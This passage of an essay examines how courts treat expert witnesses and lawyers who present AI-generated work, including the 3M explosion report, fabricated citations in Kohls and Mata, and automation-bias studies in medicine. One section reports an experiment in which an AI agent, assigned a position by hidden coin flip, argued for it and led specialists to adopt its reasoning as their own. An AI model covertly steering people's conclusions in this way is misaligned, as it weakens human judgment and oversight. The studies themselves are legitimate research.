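In *Dura Automotive Systems v. CTS* (2002), an expert presented work that his colleagues had done and that he could not have done himself. Chemicals had polluted the groundwater that supplied drinking water to Elkhart, Indiana. Dura, which faced clean-up costs, sued CTS for a share of them and needed to show that water from under CTS's plant flowed towards the city's wells. Its expert, the hydrologist Nicholas Valkenburg, relied on computer models of the groundwater that other employees of his consulting firm had made, and he admitted that he was not an expert in such modelling.

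Judge Richard Posner, writing for the Seventh Circuit, accepted that experts use assistants, who normally need not testify. The other side can question the assistants before the trial, and can ask the expert whether he supervised them and whether people in his field usually rely on such help. But these assistants had made professional judgements that Valkenburg was not competent to assess. A scientist, Posner wrote, may not be "the mouthpiece of a scientist in a different specialty". In his example, a theoretical economist who presents a colleague's statistical study cannot answer the questions it raises, so the colleague has to testify. Dura offered sworn statements from the modellers only after the deadline, and without Valkenburg's testimony it lost the case.

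Posner's rule depends on what the witness understands. B, in the dismissed employee's lawsuit, is a chemist, as A was, so he is not a mouthpiece for another specialty. In a criminal trial, however, that competence would not justify his reliance on A's testimonial statements, because *Smith v. Arizona* depends on whose statements the witness needs the jury to believe.

The mouthpiece rule fits AI fairly well. An expert who asks a chatbot to correct her grammar is using it for clerical help, but if she asks it whether a technician did his job properly, she is asking for a professional judgement and needs to know enough to assess the answer. Dura could have solved its problem by calling the modellers to testify in time, but nobody can call a chatbot, so either the expert has to be able to defend the analysis herself or the party that hired her has to prove in some other way that the system is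 reliable.

### "Prepared and signed by the witness"

Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an expert hired to testify must provide a written report before the trial, "prepared and signed by the witness". The report must contain all the opinions she will give, the reasons for them, and the facts or data she considered. It must also list her qualifications, her recent testimony in other cases and her pay. Rule 37 normally bars a party from using material it failed to disclose as required, unless the failure was justified or harmless.

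An expert can have "prepared" a report without typing every word. The drafters' note from 1993 allows lawyers to help, since many good experts are poor writers, but the report still has to reflect the testimony the witness will give. In *Manning v. Crockett* (1999), a federal judge in Illinois said a lawyer may not write an opinion "from whole cloth" and then ask an expert to sign it.

The same line applies to reports written with chatbots. An engineer who inspects a failed valve, works out why it failed and dictates her findings to a chatbot has prepared her report in the sense that matters. If the chatbot supplies the findings and she adopts them, she did not prepare the report she signs, even if she agrees with every sentence. The two reports may look the same, so the other side has to find out how she produced hers.

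### Rule 702 when the source is a chatbot

An expert who relies on AI also has to satisfy Rule 702. Suppose an engineer testifying about a sagging roof has asked a chatbot how much weight the main beam could hold. Her opinion must rest on sufficient facts, so the judge would need to know whether the prompt included the beam's real dimensions and material. If the chatbot used a standard formula that she recognises, its involvement hardly matters, because she can defend the formula and check the arithmetic. If she can't tell how it reached the figure, her qualifications don't make the method reliable. The side calling her would have to show that the chatbot answers this kind of question correctly and, under Rule 703, that engineers reasonably rely on such answers.

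Dyer, Karim and Park (2025), in *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion*, warn that AI errors that an expert fails to notice can lead to anything from a mild rebuke to the exclusion of all her opinions. They are lawyers writing about patent and other intellectual property suits, where a party often cannot prove its case or the amount it is owed without an expert.

Using a chatbot does not disqualify an expert, as *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025) shows. The head of an axe came loose and injured the plaintiff. His expert, Mark Lehnert, thought the maker should have pinned the head to the handle rather than rely on glue. According to Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design*, Lehnert finished his report and then asked ChatGPT about the best way to secure a "hammer head to the handle". The defendant argued that this made his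 testimony unreliable. It also objected that he had no engineering degree, though Midpage's case summary, *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools*, credits him with decades of product design experience. The judge held a hearing on both points and let him testify.

That case was easy because Lehnert had formed his opinion before he used ChatGPT and could defend it without relying on the chatbot. ChatGPT's agreement added little, because a system trained on ordinary advice about tools will tend to repeat it. The greater danger is that jurors would treat its answer as a second expert's opinion, as they might have treated Longoni's in *Smith*.

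### The 3M report

A lawsuit in Houston produced a much more detailed record of how an expert had used a chatbot. On January 24, 2020, an explosion at the Watson Grinding and Manufacturing plant killed three people and wrecked many nearby homes. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board traced it to a rubber welding hose. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) describes the hose as badly crimped and in poor condition. It came loose and leaked propylene, which ignited when an employee turned on the lights.

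Survivors and homeowners sued the conglomerate 3M, which serviced the plant's gas detectors, alleging that it had not done so properly. 3M blamed Watson Grinding for the explosion and hired Josh Autenrieth, a mechanical engineer at Knighthawk Engineering, to assess whether its technician had met the standard of care. Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026) puts his rate at $475 an hour and the cost of his 30-page report at $90,000.

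On June 10 Autenrieth asked ChatGPT to "create an exceptional expert witness report" defending 3M's standard of care. He told it to show "how 3M is 0% at fault" and how well his own background suited him to give the opinion. Swift (2026) reports in *AI prompts in discovery* that a draft came back 17 minutes later. It opened with a statement that Autenrieth had been asked to evaluate whether 3M's technician met the standard. Further down the same page, it said that the court should divide legal fault, then concluded that 3M had "0% technical causative responsibility". In another exchange Autenrieth asked "what am I looking at?" about pictures of gas detection equipment he had uploaded.

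The opposing lawyers found out because one of them thought a chatbot had written a five-page document called a "citation overlay". They asked for his chat history during his deposition, the sworn questioning of a witness before trial. The deposition stopped for three hours while he collected 350 pages of conversations.

3M then tried to disqualify its own expert, and the plaintiffs called him to the stand instead. He admitted there that ChatGPT had produced most of his report but defended his credentials as an expert, according to Irish Legal News' *US: Expert witness' exposed ChatGPT prompts highlight risk of AI use*, which summarises Koebler's reporting. In August 2026 the jury found 3M 30% responsible for the explosion and awarded $61.5 million to 24 survivors, according to *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026), a press release from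 the law firm Arnold & Itkin. 3M denies responsibility and plans to appeal.

### What the 3M record proves

The prompts are much better established than the share of the report that ChatGPT wrote, because Autenrieth wrote them and handed them over himself. The often repeated figures for that share come from his opponents. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* attributes "more than 80%" to the plaintiffs, and the range of 85% to 90% that also appears in press accounts is their lawyers' estimate. Autenrieth reportedly admitted only that ChatGPT wrote a majority of the report. The verdict doesn't settle who wrote it, because the jury was deciding who was responsible for the explosion.

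The prompts probably hurt 3M, but they may not be why it lost the case, since it had already lost a similar one. In November 2025, another Houston jury awarded more than $118 million to seven victims of the same explosion and found 3M partly liable, according to Moye Law Firm's *Jury Awards $118 Million to Victims of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2025).

The prompts also don't prove that the report was wrong. An engineer who had spent weeks on the evidence and sincerely concluded that 3M was blameless might use the same words to ask a chatbot to write up that conclusion. The request for praise of his background is unattractive, but experts do have to set out their qualifications. The question about the photographs is harder to explain away. He may only have wanted the name of a particular model, but someone judging whether a technician serviced a gas detector correctly should usually be able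 to recognise one.

Even on the generous reading, the report misled its readers by presenting its conclusion as the result of an evaluation, when Autenrieth had specified that conclusion before ChatGPT wrote anything. This is the first direction of responsibility laundering, in which a person's standing makes a machine's text persuasive. The laundering failed because Autenrieth was available for questioning and his conversations with ChatGPT had survived.

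### Who gets to see the prompts

Autenrieth's instruction exists in writing because he gave it to a machine. A human ghostwriter could have produced the same report and left much less evidence. Swift points out that an expert's client can convey what it wants with a hint or a tone of voice, but a chatbot has no information about who is paying, so the user has to spell out what they want.

In American litigation, the other side is not automatically entitled to read such instructions. The 3M case was in a Texas state court, which has its own rules. Federal courts follow Rule 26, which since 2010 has protected drafts of an expert's report in any form and most messages between the expert and the lawyers who hired her. Before then, experts avoided writing things down, and lawyers spent a lot of money fighting over early drafts.

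An expert could therefore argue that the text a chatbot wrote for her is a draft. That argument is reasonable for a paragraph she asked it to polish, but weaker for her prompt, which is an instruction rather than a version of the report. The protection for lawyers' messages doesn't help, because a chatbot is not her client's lawyer. The same rule also requires her to disclose the basis of her opinions and the facts or data she considered. If the chatbot supplied those, protecting the exchange as a draft would hide information the report is supposed to disclose.

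Judges have begun to rule that experts' AI prompts are subject to disclosure. Swift wrote in August 2026 that at least one American court had held an expert's prompts open to discovery as part of her methodology, though the ruling was under challenge. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (December 2, 2026) describes a federal district judge's decision about prompts that an expert's team had used to choose which documents she would review. The judge held that, under Rule 26, the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, but nobody had kept a complete record of them.

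The decision goes further than the 3M case, because those prompts were not used to write anything, only to determine what the expert saw. This can matter just as much. Suppose a company has a million emails about a faulty brake, and the expert's team asks an AI system to find the ones that discuss safety testing. If the system leaves out complaints from drivers, she may analyse what she receives carefully and still reach the wrong answer. She also cannot reveal the omission under questioning, because she does not know about it.

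Will Moye, a lawyer for the 3M plaintiffs, concluded that lawyers must check how their own experts work, "knowing you can subpoena the prompts". But Swift expects people to learn not to write candid prompts. They might ask for five versions of a report and pick the one they like, which would leave no record of what they wanted. A complete log would still include the rejected versions, but an expert who used a personal account and deleted the conversations might leave nothing to find.

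### Weber, Kohls and Concord

Courts have penalised experts for different failings in their use of AI. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), the New York probate case in which the judge tested Copilot, the main problem was that the expert could not explain his work. A beneficiary of a family trust accused the trustee of mismanaging it by keeping a property in the Bahamas. The beneficiary's expert, Charles Ranson, estimated how much the trust would have earned from other investments and said he had used Copilot to check his figures. He could not remember what he had typed, which sources Copilot had used or how it had reached its result.

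The judge then asked Copilot what $250,000 in a particular investment fund would have grown to between 2004 and 2021. It gave $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000 on three computers. A calculation with fixed inputs should not vary at all, although a difference of about 0.3% would rarely change the outcome of a lawsuit. The judge refused to accept AI calculations blindly and rejected Ranson's estimate of the damages, partly for reasons unrelated to Copilot. He also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, so that the court can hold a hearing on its reliability.

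Ranson and Lehnert both used a chatbot only as a check. Lehnert could show what he had asked it, and his opinion was complete without its answer. Ranson told the court about his check but could not say what it covered, so the check only made his estimate look confirmed.

In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), the plaintiffs asked a federal judge to block a Minnesota law that banned certain deepfakes intended to influence elections. The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, submitted a declaration on the dangers of deepfakes by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The declaration cited two articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. Hancock stood by its substance, but explained that he had used GPT-4o while drafting and that it had filled in places where he had left himself a note to add a citation.

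Hancock could probably have defended the substance of his declaration under questioning, since it was his own field. Judge Laura Provinzino still excluded the declaration and would not let the state file a corrected one. She wrote that citing invented sources "shatters his credibility with this court" (quoted in Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief*, 2025). Hancock had signed under penalty of perjury, and a judge who reads a declaration instead of hearing a witness has to be able to rely on that oath. The exclusion did not hurt the state much, because she refused to block the law anyway.

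The error in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* (2025) was smaller. Music publishers had sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, over song lyrics. One of the company's data scientists, Olivia Chen, submitted a declaration about how large a sample of Claude's output the parties should examine. It cited a real article, with a working link, but gave the wrong title and authors. Anthropic's lawyers explained that one of them had used Claude to format the citation and that their check had missed the mistake.

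The lawyers had introduced the false content, and it didn't affect Chen's reasoning. The judge struck out the paragraph that contained the citation and let the rest stand. She also counted the episode against Chen's credibility as an expert, according to Super Lawyers' *How AI Evidence Is Changing Expert Testimony*. Although that seems harsh on a witness who had read the right article, Chen signed the declaration, and signers who aren't responsible for errors that others add have little reason to read the final version.

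None of these courts made concealment the main ground for its decision, though nobody had disclosed the use of AI before submitting the work. Concealment was a much larger part of the 3M case, where the report's neutral opening hid the instruction behind it. *Weber* is the only one of the four cases in which the court imposed a general duty to disclose.

### Whether a false citation should sink an opinion

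Judges disagree about how much an invented source should count against the rest of an expert's work. The Volokh Conspiracy reported a decision with the opposite outcome to *Kohls*. An expert named Sawyer had not checked what an AI tool gave him and had cited sources that did not exist. The judge thought Sawyer might have to pay the other side's costs and that its lawyers could question him about the citations at trial, but kept his opinions in the case because they were "otherwise the product of reliable scientific methodology". An appeal to the district judge had no effect because she had already ended the case on other grounds.

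A federal judge in Washington State was much less forgiving. Law360's *Bot Errors Doom Expert's Credibility In Tainted-Supplement Suit* describes a US Army nurse's lawsuit claiming that the company Thesis Nootropics had sold supplements containing amphetamines. The judge disposed of the case after concluding that a key expert had destroyed his credibility by submitting false citations generated by a bot. The judge had good reason to be impatient, because the plaintiffs' lawyers had recently been sanctioned for much the same thing.

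A false citation in an expert's report does not make his test of a supplement for amphetamines any less accurate. But readers who cannot repeat the test have to judge it partly by the parts of the report they can check. If he did not open the articles he cited, they have less reason to think he checked his measurements.

How the court will use the evidence should also matter. If Sawyer had testified, jurors could have heard him explain the citations and decided how far to trust him. Provinzino had a written declaration and no jury. Excluding the declaration may have been a stronger response than the error alone deserved, but she had fewer ways to find out what else was wrong with it.

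### The lawyer's signature

Lawyers routinely present other people's work, as when a partner signs a brief that a junior colleague wrote. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows this but holds the signer responsible for it. At least one lawyer must sign every written motion and similar paper. A lawyer who presents one to the court certifies that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", they believe the legal claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and the factual claims have or are likely to have supporting evidence.

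The Supreme Court held in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989) that a lawyer who signs a paper represents that he "personally has applied his own judgment" to it, and cannot leave that judgment to a trusted subordinate or partner. Congress and the courts have since changed Rule 11 so that the lawyer's firm normally shares the responsibility, but the signer still has it. The signer's duty resembles Mirończuk's "authorial warrant", except that a judge can enforce it.

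In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the case that made the problem famous, court decisions invented by ChatGPT reached a judge through two lawyers. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to research a claim by a passenger whose knee had been struck by a serving cart on a flight. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, without checking the citations. When the airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, the two men stood by them for weeks. Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that there was nothing "inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool for help, and put much of the blame on their failure to withdraw the brief when they had the chance.

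Judges have imposed much harsher penalties than fines of that size. In 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs. The judge had found inaccurate or fictitious citations in three of his filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. In June another judge removed the lawyers on both sides of a case after finding that both sides had used AI, according to *This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario* (Amir, 2026).

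Penalties have not stopped the errors. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin, who keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, had listed several hundred by late 2025. Law360's *Attys Can Curb AI Error Fallout With Candor, Accountability* observes that new ones were still appearing every month nearly four years after ChatGPT's launch. Such counts include only the errors that somebody caught and leave out lawyers who used AI and checked its work, so they can't show how often AI-assisted filings go wrong.

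Rule 11 applies when a lawyer files an expert's declaration to support a motion, as Ellison's office did with Hancock's. It exempts the disclosures that parties exchange before trial, so a lawyer who sends the other side an expert's report is not certifying it as he would a brief. Provinzino suggested that a reasonable inquiry may now require lawyers to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified what it produced. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), a law firm's review of such cases, likewise advises lawyers to check their experts' declarations and reports before submitting them.

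### Punishing a relay and excluding one

Rule 11 and the surrogate-analyst cases both deal with people who present work they did not do, but Rule 11 allows it. A lawyer may file a brief written entirely by ChatGPT if he has read the cases and the argument is sound. He does not have to produce the machine or explain how it found the cases. But a prosecutor usually can't introduce an absent analyst's testimonial findings through a substitute, however carefully the substitute has checked the file.

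The timing also differs. A defendant can object to a surrogate before the jury hears the testimony, without showing that the laboratory made a mistake, whereas judges usually apply Rule 11 after somebody has found one. In principle, the rule doesn't require a mistake. In *Garr v. U.S. Healthcare* (1994), a federal appeals court upheld sanctions against lawyers who had signed close copies of another lawyer's complaint without making their own inquiry. The court adopted the view that a "shot in the dark" deserves a sanction even if the filing turns out to be right. But a judge who sees a correct brief has no reason to ask whether the lawyer who signed it had read it.

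This is less of a weakness for legal arguments than it would be for evidence. Anyone with access to a law library can check whether a case exists and supports the argument, so the opposing lawyers and the judge can test a brief without questioning its author. They cannot retest a powder that the laboratory destroyed after A tested it. If courts let B repeat A's result and promised to punish him for a false one, they would seldom punish him, because nobody could discover the error.

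The mouthpiece rule is closer to the surrogate rule, since it can keep an opinion out before anyone has proved it wrong. But exclusion does not always help the side that was misled. In the Houston trial, 3M wanted Autenrieth disqualified after paying for his report, while the plaintiffs wanted the jury to hear from him. If the court had simply removed him, 3M would have lost its expert, but the jurors would never have learned what he had asked ChatGPT to write.

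## How well people check the machine conclusions they pass on

Courts hold experts and lawyers responsible for what they sign, partly in the hope that people who must answer for a machine's work will check it and catch its mistakes. Researchers have tested this by giving professionals machine advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. Most of the participants have been doctors, because a scan or a case history usually has a known right answer. All the studies used test cases instead of observing ordinary practice, so they are better evidence of how reviewers fail than of how often they fail.

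### Radiologists

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, automation bias (accepting a machine's output too readily) first attracted attention in aviation. The best-known medical experiment is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

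| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare different mammograms, so they don't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated correctly with no suggestion. The AI system was also imaginary, so, as the review points out, the study measures how people respond to advice they think comes from AI, not how they use a real product.

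A study published in July 2026 by a University of Nottingham team avoids both problems. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers assessed 60 cases alone, and six weeks later assessed them again with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. In 14 cases, the tool failed to mark a cancer. The readers' median detection rate for those cancers was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the tool.

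In another 14 cases the tool marked something harmless, and the readers correctly cleared 39% of these with the tool, compared with 21% without it. The tool gives each mark a score out of 100 and displays any that score at least 10, so a low score may have reassured the readers. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they looked slightly less closely at the scans with unmarked cancers, but the difference (0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47) seems too small to explain much of the drop.

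Inexperience doesn't explain it either. *Automation bias in action*, a meeting abstract from the same team (Taib, Partridge and colleagues), describes ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. Experience did help in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulging arteries) in 20 brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 7 in 30 readings clear, down from 19 in 30. Very experienced readers still called 19 in 30 clear.

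When a machine misses something, it gives an expert no particular spot to examine, unlike a false alarm, which she can check and dismiss. Her skill may not help if she has stopped searching. An expert witness faces the same problem when her team uses AI to choose which documents she reads.

### Doctors using chatbots

Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

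The physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were right 90.5% and 76.1% of the time, respectively. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Because both groups had access to it, the trial measures the harm from bad advice but doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better without AI.

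In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 exam-style questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA along with the sources it cited. They judged whether the sources supported the answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

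That result reflects well on the AI's advice but less well on the physicians' review of it. The paper's counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians corrected 31 of its 92 wrong answers but rejected 67 of its right ones, so it would have done better without them. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, describes earlier randomised trials in which physicians working with a language model likewise did not reliably outperform the model alone.

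Physicians were much more likely to abandon a correct answer when they thought CORA's citations supported its wrong one. In 48 decisions, a physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the cited sources supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read the sources more generously.

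Still, the result raises a problem for the legal approach to false citations. The judges in *Mata* and *Kohls* criticised people for failing to check their sources. These physicians looked at real sources, and many still gave up a correct answer. Checking that a source exists and seems relevant is a minimum, but it can make a reviewer more confident in a mistake.

### What helped

A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used the same general method to test a remedy. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases, again with planted errors in three of ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a reliability score with a traffic-light colour. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The reliability scores helped them see where to concentrate,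 but three language models produced those scores, so machines did some of the checking, and a physician who trusts a green light is relying on another conclusion that she may be unable to explain.

Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's conclusion. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave trainee teachers at a Chinese university 12 classroom scenarios, half of them with misleading AI recommendations. In those scenarios, trainees who recorded their judgement first had about 1.9 times the odds of choosing the right plan for the right reason. Recording it first made no significant difference when the advice was sound.

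A reviewer who records her own conclusion before seeing the machine's leaves evidence of what she thought without its influence. A client or cross-examiner could use that record to tell whether she reached the same conclusion herself or adopted the machine's. This is not a complete safeguard, since the physicians in the CORA study also committed to a conclusion first.

Harm can also be rare because the machine is seldom wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI system in which pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's prediction in only 32 of 5,264 observations. By a stricter definition, they adopted its mistake in 12. But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so they adopted about one in ten of its errors. The low total is welcome, but it is not due to the pathologists' vigilance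 alone.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports less favourable results. Pathology experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times, and 38 of those changes replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make such changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

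Half the recommendations in the chatbot trials contained planted errors, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and the Nottingham test set had an unusually high share of AI mistakes. Frequent errors might make participants more suspicious than they would be at work. A doctor who has seen a system be right 500 times in a row may check the next answer less carefully than any of these participants did. GPT-4o and the model behind CORA's answers are also much less capable than today's best systems. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but reviewers won't necessarily catch a larger share of those that remain.

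### Experts who adopt the machine's reasons

Many professional conclusions cannot be checked against a known correct answer. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied such conclusions in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an experiment from the AI company Anthropic. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, analysed data with an AI coding agent and recommended whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. They faced four choices of method, each with two defensible options. A coin flip, which the participants did not know about, determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

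Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all.

Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the participants may have been persuaded by good arguments. But the experiment shows a weakness in judging people who pass on a conclusion by whether they can defend it. Many of these analysts could have given a client sensible reasons without saying "the model said so", even though a coin flip had largely determined which reasons those were. A client who wanted to know whether the analyst had considered the alternative would have to ask directly, and would first need to know that an AI agent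 had been involved.

### Measuring the reviewer's share

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have proposed a measure of how much a person contributes to decisions made with a machine. The idea is that if an observer can predict every final decision from the machine's output, the person has added nothing to the outcome. For a machine that recommends an action to a person who has the last word, Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, give this formula:

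Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

- Y is the machine's recommendation.
- Z is the final decision.
- H(Z) is the entropy of the final decision, which measures in bits how uncertain an observer is about it before seeing the recommendation. It equals −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), where p(z) is the probability of each possible decision.
- H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the observer knows the recommendation.

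The result runs from 0, when the recommendation fixes the decision, to 1, when it tells the observer nothing about it.

Suppose an insurer's software recommends paying 500 of 1,000 claims and refusing the other 500. A reviewer overrides one recommendation in twenty, 25 in each group, so she also pays 500 and refuses 500.

1. Before seeing the recommendation, an observer is as uncertain about a claim as about a coin toss, so H(Z) = 1 bit.
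2. After seeing it, the observer knows there is a 95% chance that the reviewer agreed. The remaining uncertainty is H(Z | Y) = −(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05), or about 0.29 bits.
3. Her responsibility is therefore 0.29 ÷ 1, or about 29%.

The answer is much higher than 5% because it measures the observer's uncertainty rather than the number of overrides. Even a few overrides mean the observer can't be sure of any single decision.

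The measure does not depend on why she disagreed. If she overrode one claim in twenty by rolling a twenty-sided die, she would still score 29%. If she reversed every recommendation, she would score zero, because the observer could again predict each decision from the software's output.

Most importantly, the measure ignores whether a person who agrees with the software has checked its conclusion. A reviewer who investigates all 1,000 claims and agrees with the software every time scores zero, the same as one who approves them all without reading. Only the first reviewer can answer for the decisions, so the measure can't show whether anyone is laundering responsibility. Douer and Meyer don't present it as a test of that. They say it measures causal responsibility, which they distinguish from moral and legal responsibility and from the duties of a person's role.

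Their model also predicts that a rational reviewer's responsibility will fall as machines improve, because she should defer more to a system that is better than she is at telling cases apart. In their main example, her responsibility falls below 20% once the system's ability is more than double hers. Rules that put a human in the loop may then give her a duty to supervise but little influence over the results.

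Two laboratory experiments on Israeli students, mostly of engineering, supported the predictions. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and measured responsibility across six groups. The main exception was students who were poor at the task but had a much better system. They overestimated themselves and relied on the system too little, much as the physicians rejected many of CORA's correct answers. A high responsibility score can therefore mean that a reviewer is making the decisions worse.

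The formula describes an average over many decisions and assumes that the reviewer's behaviour is stable, so it can't settle who was responsible for a single accident. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, offer two further measures for that purpose. The first compares three estimates of the facts: one from the machine's information alone, one from the person's own observations alone, and one that combines both as well as possible. The person's share is:

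Share = D(combined, machine) ÷ [D(combined, machine) + D(combined, own)]

D is the distance between two estimates, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). In one example, a system's alert implies a 72% chance of a real problem, while the person's own observation implies 1%. Combined, the two imply an 8% chance. D is 0.58 between the combined estimate and the machine's, and 0.16 between the combined estimate and the person's, so the person's share is about 79%.

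The second measure is how reasonable her action was, given what she knew. It equals 1 if she chose the action with the best expected result, and falls towards 0 as her choice gets worse. In the example, she ignores the alert, and the alert turns out to be correct. She still scores 1, because an 8% chance did not justify acting on it. An investigator could use this measure to protect someone in a moral crumple zone from blame for a decision that was sensible at the time.

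These measures treat agreement better. If the reviewer's own observations point to exactly the same estimate as the machine's, her share is 50%, not zero. But to calculate her share, an investigator has to know what she observed, which a signature on a report doesn't record.

### Whether jurors discount weak evidence

If a witness misses a mistake in a machine's conclusion, cross-examination may still reveal it to jurors, but this helps the defendant only if they then give the conclusion less weight. In its brief supporting George Johns, the Southern Center for Human Rights argued that jurors largely disregard the limitations of forensic science even when told about them beforehand. It cited *Improving Juror Assessments of Forensic Testimony* (2023), by Devon LaBat and colleagues.

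This is limited support for a broad claim. The brief argues for one side, and it cites the article's second page, where authors usually summarise earlier research rather than their own results. A warning before the testimony also differs from hearing an expert admit a weakness under questioning or another expert explain it. The claim is more relevant to the warning to jurors suggested in the draft note to proposed Rule 707, which will do little if jurors ignore it.

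The brief also cites a 2000 law review article for the point that jurors often mistake a forensic statistic for the probability of guilt. A juror who made that mistake with TrueAllele's ratio of 5.88 billion for the amplifier cord in *Wakefield* might stop considering other ways the defendant's DNA could have reached the cord.

If jurors do undervalue weaknesses, that is a reason to keep untestable conclusions out of trials. It would also mean that bringing the original analyst to court may change fewer verdicts than the Confrontation Clause cases suggest. But questioning can reveal an error even if it doesn't persuade the jury. In the California case that Kagan described in *Williams*, the analyst realised after cross-examination that she had switched the samples, a mistake that a surrogate could not have recognised from memory.

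*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people without special expertise answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants with access to the advice almost never declined. They were right about a third as often as those without it, but nearly twice as confident.

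The choice of questions partly explains the low accuracy, but not the reluctance to say "I don't know". Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones made participants rely on the AI less and decline to answer more often, though still far less often than people without AI. These participants had no opposing lawyer to point out the AI's mistakes, so the study may exaggerate the danger in a trial. The results apply more directly to an employee who consults a chatbot alone and passes on its answer.

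### Who gets the blame

People do blame machines. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports surveys of two groups of 200 people about bail decisions. The scenarios drew on real Florida defendants' records and their scores from COMPAS, the risk program in *State v. Loomis*. In one survey, a human or an AI system advised on bail, and in the other, the human or AI system made the decision.

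Respondents blamed AI systems and humans about equally for the same outcome, and were similarly willing to hold them liable. But they assigned humans more responsibility for carrying out and overseeing the task. They also expected both to justify their decisions. If a lender tells a rejected applicant "the system decided", the applicant may therefore direct some of his anger at the system, but he will probably still want a reason.

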